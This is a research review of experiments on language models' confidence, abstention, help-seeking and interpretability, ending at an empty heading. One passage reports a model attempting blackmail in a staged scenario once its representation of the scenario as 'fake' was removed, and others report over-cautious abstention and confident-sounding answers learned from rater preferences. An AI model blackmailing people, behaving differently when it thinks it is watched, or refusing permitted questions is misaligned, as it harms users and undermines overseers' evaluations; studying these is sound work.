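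A counting task shows what the J-space adds. The model read a passage broken into lines of similar length and was asked to continue it. It broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have been tracking how many characters they contained. Yet no numbers appeared in the J-space, and the line breaks stayed where they were when the experimenters swapped the representations of numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties. When the experimenters asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and in one example the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The results were similar across eleven passages.

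The same information can thus drive an automatic process without entering the J-space, and enter it when a task requires the model to report it or reason with it. A signal about reliability could behave the same way. It might make a model decline a question or recheck a sum without entering the J-space, much as typists slow down after errors they don't notice. If someone asked how confident the model was, the signal might enter the J-space, where the model could put it into words, compare it with another estimate or apply a new rule to it.

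Whether this happens is an open question. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop global workspace theory and corresponded with the Anthropic team while it was revising the paper. They distinguish the global availability of information from self-monitoring, and consider global availability well supported in the model but see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They say it would be important to find out whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge.

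The closest evidence so far comes from an experiment on suppressing thoughts. The model had to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It usually failed, and the concept appeared in the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared there in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. In the base model the figures were 17% and 30%, and neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, but say they haven't shown that the words respond to the failure rather than just to the instruction. To meet the 2014 definition, the signal would also have to change what the model does next.

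The method has limits that matter particularly for confidence. It yields a list of words without showing how they relate, so "unsure" might describe the model, the user or a character in a story. It also finds only concepts named by a single token, and swapping number words worked poorly in the tests, so it could easily miss a graded signal of reliability.

The J-space suggests a way to test the 2014 prediction about mental load in a language model. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time, and holding a concept in mind made the model somewhat worse at arithmetic. If stated confidence depends on the J-space, giving the model something else to hold there should reduce the accuracy of its confidence statements more than it impairs automatic control, such as declining hard questions.

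### Four tests

When a model writes "I'm about 60% sure", the statement may help the model control its own work, inform a reader, do both, or merely copy the way people write. Each possibility predicts a different pattern of results.

| Test | Control | Communication | Both | Imitation with neither function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statement predict the model's later choices, on questions of equal difficulty? | Yes, and better than the internal signal alone | No better than the internal signal alone | Yes, and better than the internal signal alone | No |
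| Does changing the internal signal change the choices? | Yes, and more so if the model first states its confidence | The statement changes, but stating it makes no difference to the choices | Yes, and more so if the model first states its confidence | The statement doesn't follow the signal |
| Does the statement shift with the audience? | No | Yes, in ways that help the listener, while the choices stay the same | Yes, and the choices may shift with it | Yes, wherever human writers would change their tone |
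| What did training reward? | The model's own results | The listener's results | Both | Resemblance to human writing |

The choices in the first two tests could be whether to decline a question, run a search or redo a calculation. The questions have to be equally difficult, for the same reason as in the experiments on people's second looks. Researchers can also check whether a model's statements predict its own errors better than the errors of a second model of similar skill. If they don't, the statements may reflect only how hard the questions look.

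The second test is the most informative because the experimenter intervenes instead of only comparing, steering the activations towards more or less certainty and seeing what changes. But one implicit signal may drive both the model's choices and its reports, as it may when people take a second look, so the test has to compare trials in which the model states its confidence with trials in which it doesn't. Editing the stated number without changing the activations would isolate the effect of the words.

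For the third test, an experimenter could ask a model the same question while telling it that its reader is a cautious colleague or an overconfident one, or that it has no reader. People making joint decisions with such partners mostly changed the confidence they reported and not their private confidence, which is the pattern in the communication column. A model whose choices follow its words might not be able to keep its reported and private confidence separate. If it overstated its confidence to please a user, it might then search less.

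Telling a model that nobody will read its statement may not work, however. In a made-up scenario in which a model could blackmail an executive, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space as the model processed the prompt. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after they removed these representations. Whether a model represents a situation as staged can therefore change what it does, and a model told that its note is private may still represent the note as one that will be read.

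Training has the role for models that evolution has in the 2014 argument, with the advantage that developers know what they rewarded. But a reward doesn't determine how a model earns it, and an ability that training produced for one purpose may serve another. Rewards can also fit none of the four columns. Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that people who rate models' answers prefer those without expressions of uncertainty, so training on their ratings may teach a model to sound sure. Confident statements learned this way influence listeners but don't indicate how reliable the answers are.

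The 2014 test for monkeys reverses a betting rule so that large bets pay off only after probable errors. A monkey would have to learn the new rule by trial and error, but an experimenter can tell a language model to answer only the questions it is likely to get wrong. If the model did this well without practice, it could use its uncertainty for more than one fixed response. However, it might also succeed by picking questions that look hard to anyone, so the test should use questions that look easy but that this particular model tends to get wrong.

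## Does a language model's confidence control what it does?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, argue that language models decide whether to answer a question by comparing an internal sense of confidence with a threshold. In their four-phase study at Google DeepMind, models first answered questions without being able to abstain, then answered them again with that option. The researchers next changed one model's activations to see whether it abstained more or less often, and finally told all the models how confident they had to be to answer. The results show clearly that confidence predicts abstention, but less clearly that it causes it. Other studies have found that models respond poorly when the penalty for making a mistake or asking for help changes.

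### Confidence before abstention is possible

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. For each one, the researchers had a language model write three wrong options, one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar, and one unrelated. For a question about who received an engineering award in 2010, the wrong options included Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

Each model answered 1,000 of these questions with a single digit. The researchers calculated the model's log-probability confidence by rescaling the probability of the chosen digit, using a separate set of 1,000 questions. To measure its stated confidence, they used another prompt that showed the model the question and its own answer and asked it to pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a tenth of the scale. Neither prompt mentioned abstaining, so neither measure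 could simply be measuring the model's tendency to abstain.

The four models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. None of the four is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, and the prompts asked for the answer alone. The results therefore concern confidence in recalled facts. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether models use confidence in the same way when they reason at length.

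### Choosing to abstain

The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to not answer. The instructions said that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct answer. GPT-4o, which had got 63.7% right when it had to answer, now abstained on 56.6%, got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong.

Kumaran and colleagues described these choices with a formula for the probability of abstaining:

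Pr(abstain) = σ(*β*₀ + *β*₁ × *C* + *β*₂ × *D*)

Here *C* is the log-probability confidence from the earlier phase, *D* measures how easy the question is, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The researchers fitted the three *β*s to the model's choices. A negative *β*₁ means the model abstains less when it is more confident. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the formula gives a probability of one half.

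GPT-4o has a reported implicit confidence threshold of about 77%, but the shift from abstaining to answering around it is gradual. A 10-point increase in confidence lowers the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, so the model often answers when its confidence is below the threshold and often abstains when it is above.

The 77% threshold is uncertain because the published coefficients give two different values. With confidence as the only predictor, the coefficients are *β*₀ = 2.746 and *β*₁ = −4.871, which put the threshold at 2.746/4.871, or 56%. With every predictor included, they put it near 77%. The two values should be close, because both sets of coefficients describe the same 1,000 choices and the extra predictors add little. GPT-4o abstained slightly more than half the time, and its average confidence should have been near its accuracy of 64%, so a threshold of roughly 70% would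 fit better than either.

More importantly, confidence predicted abstention much better than the alternatives did. These were how hard the question was for GPT-4o, measured by asking it 20 times with the options shuffled; how well a Wikipedia search matched the question; and a numerical summary of the question's wording. In a statistical model with all the predictors, the effect of confidence was about ten times that of any other. GPT-4o evidently wasn't just declining questions that look hard to anyone. But all the predictors together explained only a small part of the variation in its choices (a pseudo-*R*² of 0.139, where 0 means no better than always guessing the average rate and 1 means perfect prediction).

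Abstaining also did little to filter out errors. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 63.7% on all the questions to 69.1% on those it chose to answer. If it had given the same answers as before to the questions it declined, it would have been right on about 60% of them ((63.7 − 30.0)/56.6). This is a rough estimate, since its preferred answer stayed the same on only 82% of the questions.

### Steering Gemma

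To find out whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They first took questions that Gemma had answered correctly when it was free to abstain, and calculated a margin for each:

*m* = (highest probability among the four answers) − (probability of abstaining)

To find a confidence direction, they took Gemma's average activations at the last token of the prompt on 25 high-margin questions and subtracted the average on 25 low-margin ones. They then gave Gemma 500 other questions while adding this direction to its activations or subtracting it from them, at strengths from 1.5% to 6% of the activations' typical size.

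Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Averaged over the layers where steering worked best, it abstained on 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. As it answered more questions, its accuracy on the ones it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, to compare two ways steering could work. It could shift the model's confidence, measured as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining, or it could change the rule that turns confidence into a decision. They attribute 67% of the effect of steering to the shift in confidence and 26% to the change in the rule, and conclude that steering worked mainly through confidence.

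### Confidence or a tendency to abstain?

The margin depends partly on the probability of abstaining. In the high-margin group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the low-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27. So the groups differed both in how sure Gemma was of an answer and in how close it was to abstaining. The direction that separates them might represent confidence, a tendency to write "5" (the digit for abstaining), or a mixture of the two.

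The mediation analysis can't separate these possibilities, because its measure of confidence has the same flaw. Before steering, Gemma's best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25, which leaves 0.38 for the other three answers. Suppose steering only doubles the weight on "5", the option to abstain. The weights now add up to 1.25, so the probability of the best answer falls to 0.37/1.25, or 0.30, and that of abstaining rises to 0.50/1.25, or 0.40. Gemma now abstains, although its best answer is as likely as before relative to the other three. Yet measured confidence changes by (0.30 − 0.37) − (0.40 − 0.25) = −0.22.

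The shift measured this way is almost bound to carry much of the effect. Gemma always gave the most probable response, so it abstained exactly when the probability of "5" exceeded that of the best answer. Anything that changes whether it abstains has to change the difference between these two probabilities. The 67% also can't be read as a share of the total, because the analysis leaves a further direct effect and the three parts add up to about 130%. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the formula is nonlinear. Taking difficulty into account gave a similar figure, 71%, but doesn't address this problem.

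Kumaran and colleagues compared steering with no steering, not with steering by the same amount in random directions. General disruption is still an unlikely explanation for the results, because steering in opposite directions had opposite effects. The experiment is good evidence that Gemma's activations contain something that controls abstention. It doesn't establish that this is a representation of reliability, which Shea and colleagues' definition of metacognition requires.

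The researchers wanted to take the direction from the situation in which Gemma uses its confidence to decide. A cleaner test would take it from the earlier phase, by contrasting sure and unsure answers when Gemma couldn't abstain. If adding that direction also changed whether Gemma abstained, along with the confidence it stated and its preference among the four answers, the evidence that confidence controls abstention would be much stronger.

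Another of their findings suggests that even this might not be enough. They trained a linear probe on Gemma's activations from the earlier phase, just before it answered. The probe predicted which questions Gemma would later decline, with an AUROC of 0.77 after they accounted for log-probability and stated confidence, and 0.75 when they accounted for the probabilities of all four answers. The extra information wasn't about whether the answer was right, and the researchers don't know what it is. It could be a kind of doubt that neither log-probability nor stated confidence captures, or caution about certain topics.

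### Telling the model how sure to be

In the last phase, the researchers told the models to silently estimate how likely their answer was to be right, and to give the answer only if the estimate was above a threshold *T*. Otherwise the models were to write "5", which here meant asking a perfectly informed model for advice. The threshold varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, which gave 11,000 trials for most models.

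Adding *T* to the earlier formula gives, for each level of confidence, the threshold at which a model abstains half the time. Leaving out difficulty, which matters little for GPT-4o, the rule is

*T*₅₀ = shift + scale × *C*

A model that followed the instruction exactly, and whose own estimate matched its log-probability confidence, would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1. If it were 80% confident, it would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold rose above 80%.

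| Model | Abstained when free to choose | Implicit threshold | Scale | Shift | *T*₅₀ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |

All four models abstained more when the threshold was higher and less when they were more confident. But GPT-4o was far too cautious. Under the fitted rule, when its confidence was below about 54%, it abstained more often than not even at a threshold of zero, where it should have answered everything. It also responded very gradually to the threshold, which had to rise by about 86 points to move it from abstaining 20% of the time to 80%.

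Kumaran and colleagues interpret the scale of 1.80 to mean that GPT-4o weights its own confidence nearly twice as heavily as the instruction, since one extra point of confidence offsets 1.8 points of threshold. But *C* is the experimenters' measure, and the model may be comparing the threshold with its own estimate on a different scale. If that estimate rose by 1.8 points for each point of *C*, the model could weight its confidence and the threshold equally and still produce this result.

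The result for Gemma depends on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers therefore generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma always abstain at a threshold of 100%. This was a fair way to get Gemma to do the task, but it makes Gemma seem more responsive to the threshold than it would be with a typical prompt.

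Shea and colleagues treat quick adaptation to a new rule as a mark of explicit metacognition, and these models changed their behaviour as soon as the rule stated in the prompt changed, without trial and error. But low confidence always meant abstaining. The experiment didn't include the reversal that Shea and colleagues proposed for monkeys, so a general tendency to abstain when unsure, made stronger or weaker by the number in the prompt, could produce the same pattern.

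### What stated confidence adds

Kumaran and colleagues also found that the confidence a model states when it looks back at its answer helps predict when it will abstain, beyond what log-probability confidence already predicts. In all four models, whether they were free to abstain or had a threshold to follow, each measure improved the prediction after the researchers had accounted for the other. For GPT-4o, either measure alone explained about 15% of the variation in free abstention, and the two together explained 21.5%.

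This is surprising because stated confidence was worse than log-probability confidence at predicting whether an answer was right. Its AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.60 across the models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for log-probability confidence. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance, yet it predicted Gemma's abstention better than log-probability confidence did. Recalibrating stated confidence didn't change the conclusion.

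Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model has a rich internal representation of confidence, and that its stated confidence and its log-probability confidence each capture part of it. A linear probe could predict both measures to some degree from Gemma's activations just before it answered. Stated confidence might then be second-order in Heyes and colleagues' sense, while log-probability confidence is closer to first-order.

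Learned caution could also explain the link between stated confidence and abstention. People write cautiously about some subjects, and a model that learned from their writing might both hedge and abstain on those subjects, whether or not it knows the answer. This would link the two behaviors without making either track reliability. The researchers tried to control for wording and topic, but their summary of each question kept only 23% of the variation in the original measurements. A later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), examines what stated confidence tracks.

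The stated confidence didn't cause the abstentions, because the researchers asked for it in a separate prompt and it wasn't in the text the model read when it decided whether to abstain. The experiment suggests that the model's stated confidence and its decisions to abstain have a common source. It doesn't test whether saying "I'm 60% sure" helps a model decide what to do.

### When mistakes cost more

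Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models abstain more when errors are more expensive. In their prompts, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost *λ* points, and abstaining earned nothing. If a model is right with probability *c*, answering earns *c* − (1 − *c*) × *λ* on average, so it should answer only if

*c* ≥ *λ*/(1 + *λ*)

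The confidence threshold for answering is 50% at a penalty of *λ* = 1, 91% at *λ* = 10, and 99% at *λ* = 100. The researchers raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100 for ten models, including some reasoning models, on tests ranging from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The models kept answering nearly every question. Their stated confidence also barely changed, which was reasonable because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

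Wang and colleagues then applied the formula to each model's stated confidence and counted the model as abstaining whenever that confidence was too low. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score. GPT-5-mini, for example, went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The models were therefore stating doubts that could have improved their scores, but they weren't acting on them. The scores were still below zero, however, so a model that never answered would have done better. Many of the models' high-confidence answers were wrong.

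The prompts also came close to testing whether stating confidence changes behaviour. Some asked for confidence along with a decision, and one version told the model to use this confidence to decide whether to answer. Abstention hardly changed, so stating confidence did not lead these models to act on it in this task.

The apparent conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' results may come from a difference between the tasks. Kumaran and colleagues' prompts either urged caution or gave the threshold directly, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to work out the threshold from the penalty before they could compare it with their confidence. Models also differ in how readily they abstain. Llama's 4% abstention rate, which led Kumaran and colleagues to exclude it, looks much like the behaviour that Wang and colleagues found in all their models. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's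 choices might agree better with an internal probability than with the stated one they used.

### Paying for help

You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, used a measure closer to Kumaran and colleagues'. Seven openly available models, with reasoning switched off, could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point whether the model or the expert gave it, and consulting carried a fee, a charge for waiting, or both. The prompt gave the expert's accuracy. You and colleagues took each model's log-probability confidence from a separate prompt that didn't mention the expert.

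If the expert is right 80% of the time and the penalty for asking is 0.1 points, asking scores 0.7 points on average, so a model should ask when its own confidence is below 70%. Across 2,291 questions and 54 combinations of accuracy and penalty, all seven models asked more often when they were less confident. With no penalty for waiting, they asked on 38% to 98% of the tenth of questions they were least confident about, and on 0% to 52% of the tenth they were most confident about. This supports Kumaran and colleagues' finding in a different task.

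The models' decisions to ask the expert depended much less on the expert's accuracy and the points deducted for asking. When help was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the changes ranged from a fall of about 4 to a rise of about 6. Deducting 0.1 points for asking should have made the models ask less, but four of them asked 12 to 14 percentage points more often. When asking lost 1.5 points, even a right answer from the expert scored −0.5, which is worse than the 0 for a model's own wrong answer. The models still asked on 21% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

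That last result is especially useful because it doesn't depend on any measure of confidence. No belief about the model's chances of answering correctly could justify asking at that charge. In a wider check of 46 models, 28 clearly asked on more than 5% of questions at the highest charge, and 16 on more than half.

The models seem to have trouble combining the numbers. All seven could nearly always say which of two numbers was larger. But when they received their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost, they chose the better action on only 59% to 69% of trials, where always making the same choice would have given 50%. When the prompt also gave the expected score of each action, they chose correctly on 83% to 99.7% of trials. In real question answering, however, a table of these scores made the three models tested worse at answering the questions.

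In those three models, You and colleagues also copied activations from a run with one cost or wording into a run of the same question with another, and compared the effect with that of random changes of equal size. In 18 of 36 comparisons, the copied activations shifted the choice as predicted in both directions. This shows that the models represent costs and wording in a form that affects their choices. It doesn't show the same for confidence, but the random changes are a control that Kumaran and colleagues' steering experiment lacked.

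In a further experiment, eight models either answered trivia questions themselves or requested an answer from a larger model. A program then used the models' stated confidence, after rescaling, to choose whichever source had the higher expected score. With all the answers held fixed, it earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices did. But a program that used only each model's average accuracy, with no information about the particular question, did as well or very slightly better. So the gain came from choosing by expected score, and stated confidence contributed nothing.

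Training can improve these choices. You et al. trained three models to pick the action with the higher expected score, and the models' losses from bad choices fell by 59% to 87% on new questions. But the models became less consistent across conditions that differed only on the surface. For example, asking an expert who is 90% accurate, with a 0.2-point penalty, has the same expected score (0.7) as asking one who is 80% accurate, with a 0.1-point penalty. The models treated these two options alike less often after training than before.

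### Delegating and acting on stated beliefs

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), by Christopher Ackerman, describes a game in which a model can answer a question or hand it to a teammate, designed to discourage models from relying on signs of difficulty that anyone could see. Ackerman compared the models' choices with their entropy, a measure of how evenly they had spread their probabilities over the possible answers in an earlier test. After he accounted for those visible signs, the choices in most cases followed entropy more closely than the models' confidence ratings did. Nagamura and colleagues found a similar gap between people's bets and their reports.

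*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models act on the probabilities they state. The researchers gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease, then asked in a separate conversation what to do. Their method doesn't assume that the models value any particular outcome. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of having a disease but chooses treatment for only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the others given 30%, the model's choices reflected information that its stated probability left out. The researchers found such gaps, but they were small for the strongest models.

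This result is more favourable than Wang and colleagues', partly because Yamin and colleagues used a different standard. A model could pass their test while putting far too little weight on the harm of a mistake, as long as its choices depended on the probability it stated. The probabilities were also about a patient's illness, not the model's own reliability, so they are what Fleming calls certainty. Pal and colleagues had earlier tested whether models bet in the same direction as their stated beliefs, but without a formal standard for how closely the two should agree.

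These experiments separate the statement from the choice, so they can't show whether words about confidence influence what a model does. *Nudgeability* (2026) tests the effect of such words on reasoning models that could answer a problem or delegate it. Language expressing confidence or doubt changed how often the models delegated, in the expected direction, across several model families. The largest changes were between 53 and 70 percentage points. But the problems on which models changed their decisions were only weakly related to what they could solve alone. Where the changes were largest, they were at most 4.6 points more accurate than a comparison that ignored competence, and sometimes slightly less accurate. Without this language, the models' choices already partly reflected their competence.

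## What does a model's stated confidence track?

In the earlier abstention study, models' stated confidence helped predict which questions they would decline, but it barely separated their right answers from their wrong ones. A model might form such a rating only when asked, based on how the question and answer look at that point. Or it might report an assessment it already made while writing the answer, which may or may not have been about correctness.

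### Does the model assess its answer before anyone asks?

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tried to tell these possibilities apart. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and a set of trivia questions, 77% of which it answered correctly. The prompt contained a question, Gemma's answer from an earlier run, a newline, and only then a request to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, after which Gemma wrote its choice.

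A language model computes the activations for each token from that token and the ones before it, so the activations at the newline right after the answer cannot depend on the request for a confidence rating that follows. If changing those activations changes the rating, Gemma must have begun to assess its answer before the request.

The researchers first steered Gemma with a direction they computed by taking its average activations on 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and subtracting the average on 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were right, so the direction couldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the newline raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effect around layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon also changed the ratings, but mostly at layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the assessment moves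 from the newline to the colon. Steering at the token just after the newline had no effect.

They then made the answer unreadable by replacing its tokens with an average over other answers, and Gemma's ratings fell to the bottom of the scale. Putting back the original activations at the newline, in a single layer, restored 24% of the lost confidence, while putting them back at the next token restored none.

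Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the newline carries confidence as well as the content of the answer. They copied the newline activations from a question on which Gemma had reported low confidence into one on which it had reported high confidence, and the other way round. Gemma's ratings moved towards those of the question the activations came from, although the prompt hadn't changed. Copying between two questions with similar ratings had much less effect.

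Finally, the researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Preventing the colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an unimportant token did. Preventing it from attending to the newline changed about 21%. Preventing the newline from attending to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect occurred at earlier layers.

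These results are good evidence that Gemma assesses its answer before it reads the request, because several kinds of intervention agree and each has a control at a neighbouring token. The evidence that it does nothing further on request is weaker. Blocking a connection had no effect, but the colon could still have received information about the question and answer through the tokens in between. Restoring the newline also brought back only a quarter of the confidence, so Kumaran and colleagues describe the saved assessment as the main route but not the only one.

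They found a similar pattern with a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and with questions from mathematics and multiple-choice tests. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, copying or restoring the newline activations still affected the rating, but erasing them did not. Information about the rating had built up over the written reasoning, so it was also available elsewhere.

### More than fluency

The early assessment might measure only fluency, meaning the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. In Heyes and colleagues' terms, the rating would then be first-order, because it would come entirely from the state that produced the answer. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the token probabilities in six ways, including their average, their minimum and how much they varied. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and the activations at the newline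 explained a further 38%.

Steering at the last token before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first token, also left the ratings unchanged. The researchers conclude that Gemma produces the answer in one computation and evaluates how well it fits the question in another, which would make its confidence second-order.

The 38% shows that the ratings track something besides fluency, but not that this other factor is the quality of the answer. On these questions, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. The other factor, whatever it was, didn't make the ratings better at identifying errors.

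### Standing by an answer

Dharshan Kumaran's later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examines what that ingredient might be. Its experiment is modelled on tasks in which a rat first chooses and then decides whether to wait for its reward. In the first phase, the model answered a question and then, in a separate call that showed it the question and its answer, rated its confidence. In the second phase, it saw the question and answer again and decided whether to "output your answer to the user" or abstain, which changed the answer to "I don't know". The rating prompt didn't mention abstaining.

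Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each confidence signal. One measures how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well it separates answers the model showed the user from answers it withheld. The difference between them is the decision-truth gap:

gap = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness)

Kumaran reasons that if stated confidence only estimates correctness, it should predict abstention no better than it predicts correctness, and the gap between the two predictions' accuracy should be near zero.

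Four models without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) answered questions from SimpleQA and from MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. All four abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but not by much. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers and 65% of its right ones. When the models rated themselves with one of the ten phrases, the gap ranged from +0.05 to +0.26 across the eight combinations of model and question set. For log-probability confidence, it ranged from −0.06 to +0.14 and was usually close to zero.

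The gap remained when the prompt no longer warned that some questions had no correct answer, although GPT-4o then withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%. It also doesn't matter whether the model picks a phrase or gives a number from 0 to 100. Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, including the reasoning models described below, the mean gap was +0.16. For log-probability confidence, the mean gap over 23 combinations was not significantly different from zero. The 46 values aren't independent, since they come from only eight models, but Kumaran also tested for this.

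Stated confidence has a large gap mainly because it is worse than log-probability confidence at predicting correctness. In the models without reasoning, the average AUROC for correctness was 0.59 for the phrases and 0.71 for log-probability confidence. Adding the median gaps, +0.13 and +0.02, gives about 0.72 and 0.73 for abstention. The estimate is rough because medians and averages don't strictly add up, but it suggests that the two signals predicted abstention about equally well. The paper's title could give the impression that stated confidence is the better guide to what a model will do.

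### An honest estimate can also produce a gap

Suppose a model states 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% confidence for six answers and withholds every answer it rates below 65%. Its stated confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If the answers rated 70% and 40% are wrong and the other four are right, the right answer has the higher confidence in six of the eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.75. The gap is +0.25, although the model only estimated its chances of being right and acted on the estimate.

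Kumaran is aware of this and compares two accounts. In one, stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness. In the other, it is such an estimate plus a readiness to commit that is unrelated to correctness. In both, the model abstains when its stated confidence falls below a threshold, so both produce a gap.

Kumaran tested whether a model's stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of its evidence that it was right, or also includes a readiness to commit to the answer. He used log-probability confidence as a stand-in for that evidence. For each model and question set, he fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from log-probability confidence, and kept the residual, the part the line couldn't explain. If the line predicts 70% for an answer and the model states 90%, the residual is +20 points. He argues that if stated confidence is only a noisy estimate, the residual should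 predict nothing. If it includes a readiness to commit, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness.

When Kumaran removed log-probability confidence from stated confidence, the residual predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64 and values above 0.5 for all eight combinations. It did not predict correctness better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). When Kumaran did the reverse, the residual predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

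This test separates the accounts less well than it seems to. If the model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below a threshold, any noise in the stated confidence affects the decision too. An answer whose rating the noise has pushed down is more likely to be withheld, so the noise predicts abstention, although it has nothing to do with correctness. If the evidence and the noise both follow bell curves and the model abstains on half the questions, the AUROC with which the noise predicts abstention is

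½ + (2/π) × arcsin(√(*v*/2)),

where *v* is the share of the variation in stated confidence that is due to noise. If *v* is one half, the AUROC is 0.83. To get the 0.64 that Kumaran found, *v* need only be about 0.1. The AUROC for correctness is exactly 0.5 in every case. So a noisy estimate of correctness would produce the same pattern as a readiness to commit.

In some of the eight combinations, the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, to as low as 0.40. Kumaran takes this as evidence against the simple estimate, but the subtraction itself can cause it. If stated confidence and log-probability confidence both rise when an option sounds familiar, but only log-probability confidence also carries information about correctness, then subtracting it from stated confidence removes information that stated confidence never contained. The residual is then lower for right answers.

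The residual analysis rules out noise that affects only the rating. The rating and the decision came from separate calls, so they must share something that log-probability confidence lacks and that doesn't track correctness. This could be a readiness to commit, or the model's mistaken estimate of its chances of being right. Someone who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will say she is sure and will write "Sydney" on her quiz sheet. Her error affects both, but she is still reporting how likely she thinks she is to be right. Kumaran allows that an estimate can be badly wrong and still count as confidence, and he prefers to describe the confidence signal as "behaviour-facing".

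### Reasoning models and other ratings

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with its reasoning switched on. They answered four sets of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam, where they wrote their own answers instead of picking an option. Each model saw its written reasoning again when it rated its answer and when it decided whether to show that answer. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16.

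The comparison with log-probability confidence is weaker here because a reasoning model has usually settled on an answer long before it writes the final one. Kumaran mostly had to cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and ask for the current answer. He could measure log-probability confidence for only seven of the 16 combinations, and in four of these it predicted correctness less well than stated confidence did. Log-probability confidence therefore can't stand in for the model's evidence as it did before. The reasoning models mainly add the gap itself, which a model that acts on an honest estimate would also show.

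The wording of the request may also matter. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and on six other scales taken from a psychological theory of how people appraise situations. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. On average, the best scale had an AUROC about 7 to 10 points higher than confidence, although choosing the best scale after the fact inflates this gap.

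Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether these ratings involve self-monitoring, and a model could report high effort simply because a task looks long. But the finding suggests that models can report more about their likely errors than they do when asked about their confidence. If "How confident are you?" partly asks whether the model stands by its answer, a question about effort may avoid that.

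### What the activations show

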